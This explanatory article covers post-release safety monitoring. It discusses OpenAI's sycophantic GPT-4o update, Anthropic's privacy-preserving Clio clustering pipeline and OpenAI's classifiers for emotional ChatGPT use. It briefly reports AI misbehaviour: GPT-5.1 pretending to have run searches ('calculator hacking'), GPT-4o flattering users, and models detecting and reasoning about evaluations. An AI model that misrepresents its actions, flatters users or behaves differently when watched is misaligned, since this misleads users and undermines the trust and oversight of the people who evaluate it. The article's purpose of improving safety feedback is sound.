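# Privacy-preserving analysis of real AI conversations as a source of safety feedback

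## Why do some AI failures come to light only after release?

Usage analysis is the study of real conversations between people and an AI system. AI models do most of the reading, and the developer's staff see only general patterns, such as what people ask for and which kinds of bad answer are becoming more common. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use it, partly to learn what their customers want. It can also help make AI systems safer, because the tests that developers run before releasing a model do not catch every problem.

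Developers test a new model in several ways. In an offline evaluation, the developer gives the model a fixed set of prompts and scores the responses, often using another language model, called a judge. In red teaming, people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the new model. In an A/B test, a small group of users receives the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the developer compares ratings and usage between the groups.

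### What tests before release miss

Some AI failures come to light only after release because benchmarks and red teaming "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Clio*. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a habit known as calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for this in advance. According to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series.

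Test prompts also differ from what people really type. Developers pick difficult or hostile prompts that are likely to cause failures. This is a sensible way to learn how badly a model can behave, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model will misbehave in real use. Williams and colleagues checked one such test set, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They looked at types of forbidden content whose frequency in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The test set predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. The exact figure should be given little weight because it is based on few cases. For GPT-5.4, one of the models studied, only four of the nine types compared changed by that much.

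Tests before release can miss rare failures because they include too few conversations. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the example of a failure with a rate of 0.003%, which has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the same formula gives a chance of about 3%.

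Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how they behave. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a pool of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial developer's family, the newest model did best. OpenAI's own tests were even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

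Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test, not whether they behave differently in one. There are signs, though, that spotting tests matters in practice. In OpenAI's alignment tests, which probe for scheming and for cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model said it suspected a test too often for the results to be reliable.

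### Five stages from a failure to a tested fix

A failure that gets past the tests has to be found in use. The feedback loop is the path from that failure to a repair that works, and it has five stages:

1. Enough people meet the failure for a pattern to exist.
2. Someone detects the pattern.
3. The developer diagnoses the cause.
4. The developer makes a fix.
5. The developer checks that the fix works, ideally in real use as well as in tests.

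In a popular product, even a rare failure can occur thousands of times a week. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had held one conversation, a failure affecting one conversation in 100,000 would have occurred 5,000 times that week.

Failures that nobody anticipated are harder to detect because developers commonly rely on classifiers, models that decide whether a conversation or message belongs to a predefined category. A fraud classifier can run over every message on a platform and still miss a problem for which nobody has defined a category.

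The feedback loop takes as long as all its stages combined. A tool that detects failures a week sooner helps a lot if diagnosis takes a day, but less if diagnosis takes two months. The value of a new source of safety information therefore depends on which stage it shortens and whether that stage was the slow one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user rather than be honest. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had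 to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it chose to release the update based on those results.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

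The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained straight away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

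OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. A second account, on 2 May, was more specific but also more tentative. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company conceded that its offline tests were not broad or deep enough, that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and that it should have listened to its testers. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

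By this measure the loop looks fast, with detection after three days and a rollback after about five. But the rollback was a weak fix because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the last couple of updates were at fault. The more durable fix came with a new model on 7 August, fifteen weeks after the rollout began. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used that score in training. On the offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, which OpenAI called preliminary, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

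This failure was foreseeable. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. With a decent sycophancy test, OpenAI might well have stopped the update without studying any real conversations.

### How quickly the older signals work

User ratings arrive fastest because people click them as they chat, but they don't reveal failures that users enjoy. In April 2025, ratings failed to reveal ChatGPT's flattery and, according to OpenAI, probably helped cause it.

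User complaints can expose a fault quickly when it is obvious and affects everyone, but otherwise they can take weeks to reveal a problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Much the same happened the following spring with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) says that neither staff use nor evaluations at first reproduced the problems users described. All of these were quality faults in the software around the model, and safety failures may behave differently.

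| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (first deployment of the fix) | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
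| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The server fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, which partly explains why it lasted a month. The short-answer instruction lasted four days because Anthropic was already investigating complaints, and a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance. Tests can find failures after release if staff know roughly what to test.

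A more serious gap in complaints is that users don't report problems they don't see. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were not complaints, but Altman asked colleagues to look into them. OpenAI's investigations team was then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations, child exploitation material and similar problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and that the company did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

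Press reports tend to come later. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the discontent with Claude on 14 April 2026, after Anthropic had undone two of the three changes responsible and before it had made the third. Journalists can, however, find out what happens to users outside the chat. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. Conversation logs would not reliably record those outcomes. But 50 cases collected by reporters are not enough to estimate the rate among hundreds of millions of users.

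Surveys can reach people who would never complain, and can cover loneliness or sleep as well as the chat itself. But they are slow, and they cover only what researchers thought to ask. OpenAI's first study of its users' emotional well-being, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grew out of a voice feature introduced in May 2024, but the researchers did not survey users or run their month-long trial until that autumn.

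Public chat datasets are the most detailed signal in this group, and they are open to anyone. The best known, WildChat, contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users received free access to ChatGPT models in return for explicitly agreeing to the publication of their transcripts, with account links and obvious personal identifiers removed. The dataset cannot directly show a new model's failures, because older models wrote all the answers. It is also skewed. In the portion that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had two user turns or fewer, and very few involved the long, tool-using tasks that people now give to AI agents. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat has an unusually large number of requests for image-generation prompts. People who know their chats will be published may also avoid discussing more sensitive problems.

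### The evidence nobody can simply read

The conversations that would fill these gaps are already on the developers' servers. Sheahan and Carroll call such records the most informative evidence about how leading models behave, and note that often only the companies that built the models can access the records.

Even inside those companies, people cannot simply read the conversations. Users tell chatbots private things about their illnesses, marriages and employers' business. Reviewers would also face repetitive and sometimes distressing material. Even without these problems, there would be too much to read. At one minute each, a million conversations would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and users send millions of messages every day.

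The main drawback of restricting access to conversations is that faults become harder to diagnose. During the bugs of August 2025, Anthropic found that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults, especially conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's Clio system is an attempt to learn from such records without letting people read them. AI models read the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them.

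## How does Clio turn private conversations into general patterns?

Clio passes a large sample of conversations through a series of steps that each remove detail. It starts with full transcripts and ends with a map of topics, each with a title, a short description and a count. Tamkin and colleagues compare the result to Google Trends, a public tool that shows how popular different web searches are. They published the design, including most of the prompts, in December 2024. Anthropic has since changed parts of the system and renamed it Anthropic Insights (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

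An invented conversation can show what survives each step. Priya Raman runs a bakery called Saltmarsh Loaves in Whitby. Her landlord wants to raise the rent eighteen months before her lease ends. She pastes his letter into Claude and asks whether he can do this. Claude, which has never seen the lease, replies that clause 14 forbids it. Priya checks and finds no clause 14. She points this out, Claude apologises, and two exchanges later she has a draft reply to her landlord. The conversation contains four messages from Priya and four replies from Claude, one of which cites a made-up clause, a failure that a safety team might want to know about.

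### Drawing the sample

Clio works on a random sample of conversations, which ranged from 25,000 to about 2.3 million in the runs that Tamkin and colleagues describe. For their general study of how people use Claude, they picked a million conversations, each with the same chance of selection. To compare languages, they picked Claude's replies at random and kept every conversation that contained one. This favours long conversations. Priya's, which has four replies, would be about four times as likely to appear as a conversation with one.

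Sampling replies can also cut a transcript short, because Clio receives the conversation only up to the latest sampled reply. If the sample included only Claude's first reply to Priya, Clio would receive the claim about clause 14 but not her correction, so nothing in the transcript would show that the claim was false.

Staff can narrow the sample before the main analysis. In the months before the 2024 US elections, for example, a small model screened each conversation for any connection to American politics or voting, and Clio analysed only the conversations it flagged.

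### Asking every conversation the same questions

Clio next collects facets, which are the answers to a fixed list of questions about each conversation. In the 2024 version, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered most of these questions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) explains that such a model was chosen because it has to run once for every conversation, potentially millions of times.

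The present tool accepts four kinds of facet, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Priya's conversation might produce these answers:

| Kind of facet | Question | Answer | What Clio does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | What is the user's overall request? | To find out whether a landlord can raise a small bakery's rent before the lease ends, and to draft a reply | Groups it with similar answers |
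| Multiple-choice | Does the assistant push back on the user at any point? | No | Adds it to a tally |
| Numeric | How many times does Claude correct itself? | 1 | Adds it to a tally |
| Programmatic | How many messages did the user send? | 4 | Adds it to a tally, without using a model |

For open-ended questions, Anthropic instructs the model to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and places. This instruction is one of Clio's four layers of privacy protection, along with a minimum cluster size, a similar instruction to the model that describes each cluster, and a final audit. Tamkin and colleagues combined several imperfect layers because they found it difficult to apply a mathematical guarantee of privacy to free text.

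This step removes Priya's name, the name of her bakery, the town and the landlord's letter, but keeps her trade and her problem. The open-ended answer also leaves out the lease clause Claude invented, because the question was about her request. To group conversations by what went wrong, staff would need another open-ended question, such as "What mistake, if any, did the assistant make?" The answer might be that the assistant cited a lease clause that did not exist and withdrew it when the user objected.

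The small model does not always follow its instruction to leave out proper nouns. Tamkin and colleagues published several summaries of conversations from the public WildChat dataset. One kept the name of Jailbreak, a Roblox game the user had asked about, and another kept the name Minecraft, though neither summary identifies anybody.

A badly worded question can also produce misleading categories, which are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic reports that its teams revise their questions many times over weeks. A safety team with a new question could spend longer revising it than running the analysis.

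### Grouping answers by meaning

Open-ended answers are hard to count because people and models can describe the same thing in many ways. For example, "dispute a mid-lease rent rise" and "challenge an increase under a commercial tenancy" can describe the same request but share almost no words. Clio therefore turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers, so a program can treat the answers as points in space and measure the distances between them. The 2024 version used all-mpnet-base-v2, a freely available model whose embeddings contain 768 numbers.

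Clio embeds the answer rather than the whole conversation, so the question determines which conversations end up close together. Priya's conversation sits near those of other business tenants if the question is about the user's request. If the question is about the assistant's mistakes, her conversation might instead sit near that of a student whose essay cites a book Claude made up.

Clio then sorts the points into clusters with k-means, a standard method from statistics. Someone chooses the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. The method looks for *k* centres, and an assignment of every point to one of them, that make this total as small as possible:

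*J* = Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*(*i*)‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*, and *m*(*i*) is the centre of the cluster that contains it. *J* adds up the squared distance from each point to its centre. For example, with four points on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and *k* = 2, grouping 1 with 2 and 9 with 10 puts the centres at 1.5 and 9.5, so *J* is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Leaving 1 on its own and grouping the other three puts the centres at 1 and 7, and *J* rises to 25 + 4 + 9 = 38.

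With many points, there are too many possible groupings to check them all. The usual procedure starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. *J* never rises from one round to the next, so the procedure always stops. But it may stop at a decent grouping rather than the best one, and a different start can give a different result.

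Tamkin and colleagues adjust *k* to the size of the sample and say it can reach many thousands. They keep the exact values secret because a spammer could use them to work out how much coordinated activity is possible without forming a separate cluster.

K-means divides conversations into separate clusters, even though real conversations don't fall into neat groups. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well, but it puts each conversation into exactly one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters.

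### Dropping small clusters

A cluster must contain a minimum number of conversations and come from a minimum number of different accounts. One person might have hundreds of conversations about the same unusual illness, which would easily meet the first minimum even though they all describe that one person. Anthropic's safety staff use a separate version without this rule, since their job includes finding the accounts responsible for abuse.

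Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimums. Annamalai and colleagues use 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum, Priya's cluster would be kept only if it contained at least 49 other conversations from the sample.

The same rule hides rare failures. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations would turn up about 30 times in a sample of a million. If the minimum cluster size were 50, it could not have its own cluster even if Clio grouped all 30 cases together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Staff could partly get around this limitation by first screening a much larger sample with a yes-or-no question, but they would need some idea of what to ask.

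The current tool also merges some clusters that are too small to publish on their own. This keeps conversations that would otherwise be left out, but it produces clusters that mix different activities. One cluster might combine commercial leases with planning permission, for instance. Anthropic now intends to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which should help privacy but will make uncommon problems harder to see.

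### Writing and checking the descriptions

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, gives each cluster a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description. It receives 50 randomly chosen short answers from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 closest answers from outside it, but never the conversations themselves.

Without the contrasting answers, the model might call Priya's cluster "Help with rental problems", which would fit a neighbouring cluster about students' deposits just as well. Including them makes a more specific title more likely, such as "Advise small businesses on commercial leases and rent disputes". Anthropic asks for specific titles even when the content is harmful, and gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example.

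The model also has instructions to leave out private information, but in Priya's case the number of other conversations probably matters more. The description doesn't mention the bakery because most of the other tenants don't run one. If the sample has more than 50 conversations in this cluster, the model may never receive her answer.

A model then grades every title and description for privacy from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues treat 3 and above as acceptable. Their definition of private information covers individuals and small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. The invented titles below show roughly where the grades fall.

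| Grade | Meaning | Possible title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could identify one person or a handful | Help Priya Raman dispute a rent rise |
| 2 | Could identify a particular company or community | Help Saltmarsh Loaves dispute a rent rise |
| 3 | Might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people | Advise owners of seaside bakeries on lease disputes |
| 4 | Might identify someone, given the right context | Advise bakery owners on lease disputes |
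| 5 | Contains no identifying details | Advise small businesses on commercial leases |

The grade measures whether a text identifies someone, not whether its subject is sensitive. Anthropic's instructions to the auditing model use a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example that should score a 5. This makes sense for safety work, because an audit that removed every distressing subject would remove many of the problems staff most need to see.

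Three of the four privacy layers depend on a language model following its instructions. The fourth, the minimum cluster size, is a simple count, but it applies to clusters that models helped to form.

### Arranging thousands of clusters

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to read as a list. Clio sorts them into broader groups and then sorts those groups again. To build each level, it takes these steps:

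1. It embeds the titles and descriptions, and uses k-means to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters.
2. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood.
3. Claude merges proposals that overlap.
4. Claude places each cluster in the category that fits it best. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, so that their order does not sway the choice.
5. Claude renames each category to match what ended up in it.

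Clio uses neighbourhoods because the descriptions of all the clusters may not fit into the amount of text that Claude can process at once. The number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each level. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels, the factor is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100.

The top levels can be very vague. In the published WildChat examples, a question about concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and a request to save computing power while training a language model both fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst looking for a safety problem would usually have to look at the lower levels.

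Staff can explore the result as a tree or as a map. For the map, a program called UMAP reduces the 768 numbers in each embedding to two coordinates, so similar topics usually appear near each other. Analysts can zoom in, follow a cluster over time, or colour the map by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused. Priya's conversation now only adds one to the size of a cluster and to a few tallies. An analyst who coloured the map by how often Claude corrected itself might see that legal topics stand out, but could not tell from the map that a baker in Whitby had contributed to the pattern.

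### Finding problems that nobody has named

A classifier with fixed categories makes problems easy to count and compare over time, but it covers only the problems that staff thought to list. With Clio, staff choose a question but not the possible answers, and the categories come from the conversations themselves. Among the clusters in the study of a million conversations, Tamkin and colleagues list dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and counting the letter r in "strawberry". Probably no one would have listed the last of these in advance. Language models were known at the time for getting that count wrong, so a cluster about users' requests also pointed to a fault in the models.

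This openness has a limit, because someone still has to choose the question. Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while appearing to search, would probably not have shown up in clusters of users' requests. The affected conversations would have been spread across tax, homework, cooking and other topics that involve arithmetic. Asking what the assistant did wrong would have been more likely to reveal the behaviour, if the reading model recognised it as wrong. Such a question needs to allow the answer "nothing notable", since Anthropic warns that a model will otherwise find a fault in every conversation, however small.

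Clusters are also a poor way to measure whether a problem is growing. If "Advise small businesses on commercial leases" has 400 conversations in one run and 500 in the next, there may be more disputes, or k-means may have grouped the conversations differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what each category contains. This suggests that Clio can give a first description of an unexpected problem, and staff can then build a classifier to track it and check whether a fix has worked.

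### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

| Step | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering one open-ended question about every conversation | Claude 3 Haiku | $45.00 |
| Writing titles and descriptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.75 |
| Building the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.06 |
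| Total | | $48.81 |

Nearly all the cost comes from running each conversation through Haiku. Tamkin and colleagues assumed that an average conversation had 1,000 tokens, plus 300 tokens of instructions and a 100-token answer, where tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and developers charge for. At Haiku's prices, the input cost $32.50 and the output $12.50.

They call the estimate rough, and it looks too low in places. It leaves out the embeddings and the privacy audit. It also allows only about 1,000 input tokens for describing each cluster, but the model receives 100 answers for that job, and the same estimate puts each answer at 100 tokens. Correcting this alone would add $27 and bring the total to about $76. The six cents for the hierarchy also seems too low, since Claude has to place each of the 1,000 clusters separately.

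Even at double the published figure, analyzing a million conversations would cost less than $1,000, while one person would need roughly eight years of full-time work to read them. Longer conversations would raise the cost more. If each one were a programming session of 100,000 tokens, answering one question about 100,000 of them would cost about $2,500 at the same prices. A large developer could still afford that, but asking dozens of questions about all its traffic every day would be a noticeable expense.

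### Copies outside Anthropic

The published design is detailed enough for others to rebuild much of it. *Kura*, an open-source library by jxnl, reproduces the summaries, the clusters, the hierarchy and the map. The example in its documentation processes 190 programming conversations in about 22 seconds, without a separate step for a minimum cluster size or a privacy audit. Phylliida (2025) announced another version in *Show HN* and demonstrated it on about 400,000 conversations. This version can run on a user's own computer.

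Researchers have mostly studied Clio's protections using copies of the system. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reuses the published prompts with newer Claude models, and Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy to attack. *Urania* (2025) compares a stricter design with a much simpler version of Clio that embeds the conversations themselves, clusters them and summarises a sample from each cluster. None of these copies can match the original exactly, because Anthropic has not published its values of *k* or its minimum cluster sizes, and only Anthropic has the conversations.

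## How does OpenAI measure emotional use of ChatGPT without reading chats?

To study how people use ChatGPT for comfort and company, OpenAI's researchers first wrote a set of categories, then had a language model check each conversation against them. Clio instead derives its categories from the conversations.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al.), which describes two parallel studies. One analysed real ChatGPT conversations, and the other was a randomised trial in which paid volunteers used ChatGPT for four weeks. Both concern affective use, meaning the use of a chatbot for emotional reasons, such as managing a mood. Conversation logs don't record users' reasons, so the researchers counted affective cues, visible signs of emotion such as a user telling ChatGPT that it is a great friend.

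### How the EmoClassifiers work

OpenAI calls its set of 25 classifiers EmoClassifiersV1. Each is a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five apply to a whole conversation and cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 cover narrower cues in the user's messages, the chatbot's messages or an exchange between user and chatbot.

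| Where the model looks | Cue | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Prefer chatbot | The user would rather discuss feelings with the chatbot than with people |
| User's message | Distress from unavailability | The user is upset when the chatbot is slow or offline |
| Chatbot's message | Pet name | The chatbot calls the user "honey" or "sweetie" |
| Chatbot's message | Expression of desire | The chatbot says it wants something, such as for the user to keep talking |
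| Exchange | Relationship title | Someone asks for or accepts a title such as girlfriend or husband |

The broad classifiers run first and check for five themes. The researchers linked each narrow classifier to one or more of these themes, and it runs only if at least one of them gets a yes. Otherwise the system records a no without running it. Priya's conversation about her lease would probably get five noes, so no narrow classifier would run. But suppose a man who has just moved to a new city tells ChatGPT that he hasn't spoken to anyone all week and that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than his old friends. The loneliness classifier should return a yes, and the system could then check whether he prefers the chatbot to people and whether ChatGPT called him by a pet name. OpenAI's analysts would receive only the answers, not the name of the city or what ChatGPT told him.

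The gate saves a lot of computing because many conversations contain little emotion, but it can also cause cues to be missed. If someone cheerfully asks ChatGPT to be his girlfriend and none of the broad classifiers flags it, the question about relationship titles never runs.

All the classifiers share some general instructions. One is to ignore the content of any fiction the user wants help with. Without it, a classifier might label a novelist drafting a break-up scene as heartbroken.

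There is little published evidence on how accurate the classifiers are. Phang and colleagues checked each one against "a small set of internal conversation examples", but don't report how many examples there were, who labelled them or how often the classifier was right. They accept that the classifiers will sometimes misread a conversation, and offer the results as a description of general patterns. They also published the prompts, so outsiders can test the classifiers on their own conversations.

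In the trial, the researchers ran the narrow classifiers on every message or exchange and flagged the whole conversation if any part of it was flagged, which made long conversations more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a 50-message conversation has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance of being wrongly flagged, or about 40%.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers calculated an adjusted score. It is the chance that *K* messages, picked at random from a conversation, would include at least one yes. For a conversation with *N* messages, of which *m* got a yes:

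score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one message in 50 got a yes and *K* is 10, the score is 0.2 rather than 1. The adjustment somewhat lowered the scores of the heaviest users, who tend to have longer conversations, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In the study of real ChatGPT traffic, the model judged each conversation as a whole, so errors could not accumulate across separate message judgments. A longer conversation still contains more text that the model could misread.

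### Whose conversations OpenAI analysed

The platform study covered users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation that OpenAI had recently introduced. The researchers suspected that realistic speech would encourage emotional use. Starting in late 2024, they followed two groups. Power users had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users, by number of messages, on at least one day. They stayed in the group for the rest of the study, so it grew well beyond 1,000. Control users were a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, so neither group represents people who only type.

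The classifiers covered only voice conversations in English, and they worked from transcripts, so they could not detect a trembling voice. OpenAI also left out users who reported being under 18.

Published accounts of the research give very different totals because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 3 million | Conversations in the platform study |
| About 36 million | Classifier answers about those conversations |
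| Nearly 40 million | "Interactions", in OpenAI's public summary |
| 398,707 | Conversations in a separate, earlier comparison of text and voice |
| 4,076 | Replies to the survey |
| 31,857 | Conversations in the randomised trial |

The figure of nearly 40 million comes from OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary for general readers. It is probably the 36 million classifier answers, rounded up. Those answers average about 12 per conversation out of a possible 25, which makes sense if the gate skipped many of the questions. Reading the figure as 40 million conversations would overstate the study's size more than tenfold.

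According to OpenAI, no person read the conversations for the study. An automated process ran the classifiers, returned only their answers, and kept none of the text. It did keep a link to each user's internal identifier so the researchers could follow people over time and compare their conversations with their survey replies. Phang and colleagues say they did not use the identifier to connect these results with any other data about the user.

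OpenAI still ended up with a record of how often each of several thousand people showed signs of loneliness or dependence. This record is more sensitive than a Clio cluster, even though it contains nothing that anyone said.

### A small group of very emotional users

Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did, and they triggered a few, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

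Power users differed from one another even more. The researchers looked at about 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, and ranked them separately for each classifier by the share of their conversations that triggered it. On most classifiers, most people scored close to zero, often below 1%. Only the top tenth triggered a given classifier regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Because each classifier has its own ranking, the people ChatGPT most often calls "honey" are not necessarily those who most often seek support.

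This makes harm easy to miss. If a new model became much worse for a small group of very emotional users, the average across the whole platform might barely change, and a random sample of conversations might contain too few of theirs. Developers need to study such users separately, which is hard without a way to link conversations from the same person.

To look for changes over time, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of each power user's conversations that triggered a classifier. They included only power users with at least 14 days of activity, roughly half the group. Most lines were flat or sloped down, while a small number of people showed more and more affective cues. The downward slopes may mean little, because people joined the group on an unusually busy day and their behaviour was likely to become more ordinary afterwards anyway. For the upward slopes, the researchers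 could not tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged these users or something had happened in their lives, such as a divorce.

In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI received 2,333 replies from control users and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face. Only a minority of either group held these views.

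The comparison between survey replies and conversations covers far fewer than 4,000 people, because only around 400 had both completed the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Among them, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, as well as the narrower ones for expressing affection and seeking support. This is the study's best evidence that the classifiers detect real emotional use, but it is weakened because people chose whether to reply. The pop-up also missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and Advanced Voice Mode at first worked only on phones.

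### What the randomised trial could test

In the earlier comparison of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged signs of emotional use 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. Voice itself may not be the cause, because users choose whether to talk or type, and people who want company may prefer to talk. To test whether voice makes conversations more emotional, researchers have to assign people to use voice or text.

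Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe such a trial with 981 participants. As Phang and colleagues explain, each participant received a special ChatGPT account, agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for completing the study. Chance decided which of three versions a participant got:

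- text only
- a neutral voice, with instructions to be formal and keep its emotions in check
- an engaging voice, with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating"

The study also randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of conversation. Some received a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, others received a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could discuss anything. This produced nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

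The trial measured things that conversation logs do not record. Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | At the start |
| Socialising with family and friends | 0 to 5 | At the start |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | After one week |
| Problematic use, such as preoccupation or loss of control | 1 to 5 | After one week |

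Because the last two had no measurement at the start, the trial could miss any effect on them that appeared within days.

When participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, the large gap between the two disappeared, and Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues. ChatGPT's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either the engaging or the neutral voice. So the gap in the logs probably arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice. The engaging voice showed more emotion than the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion of their own.

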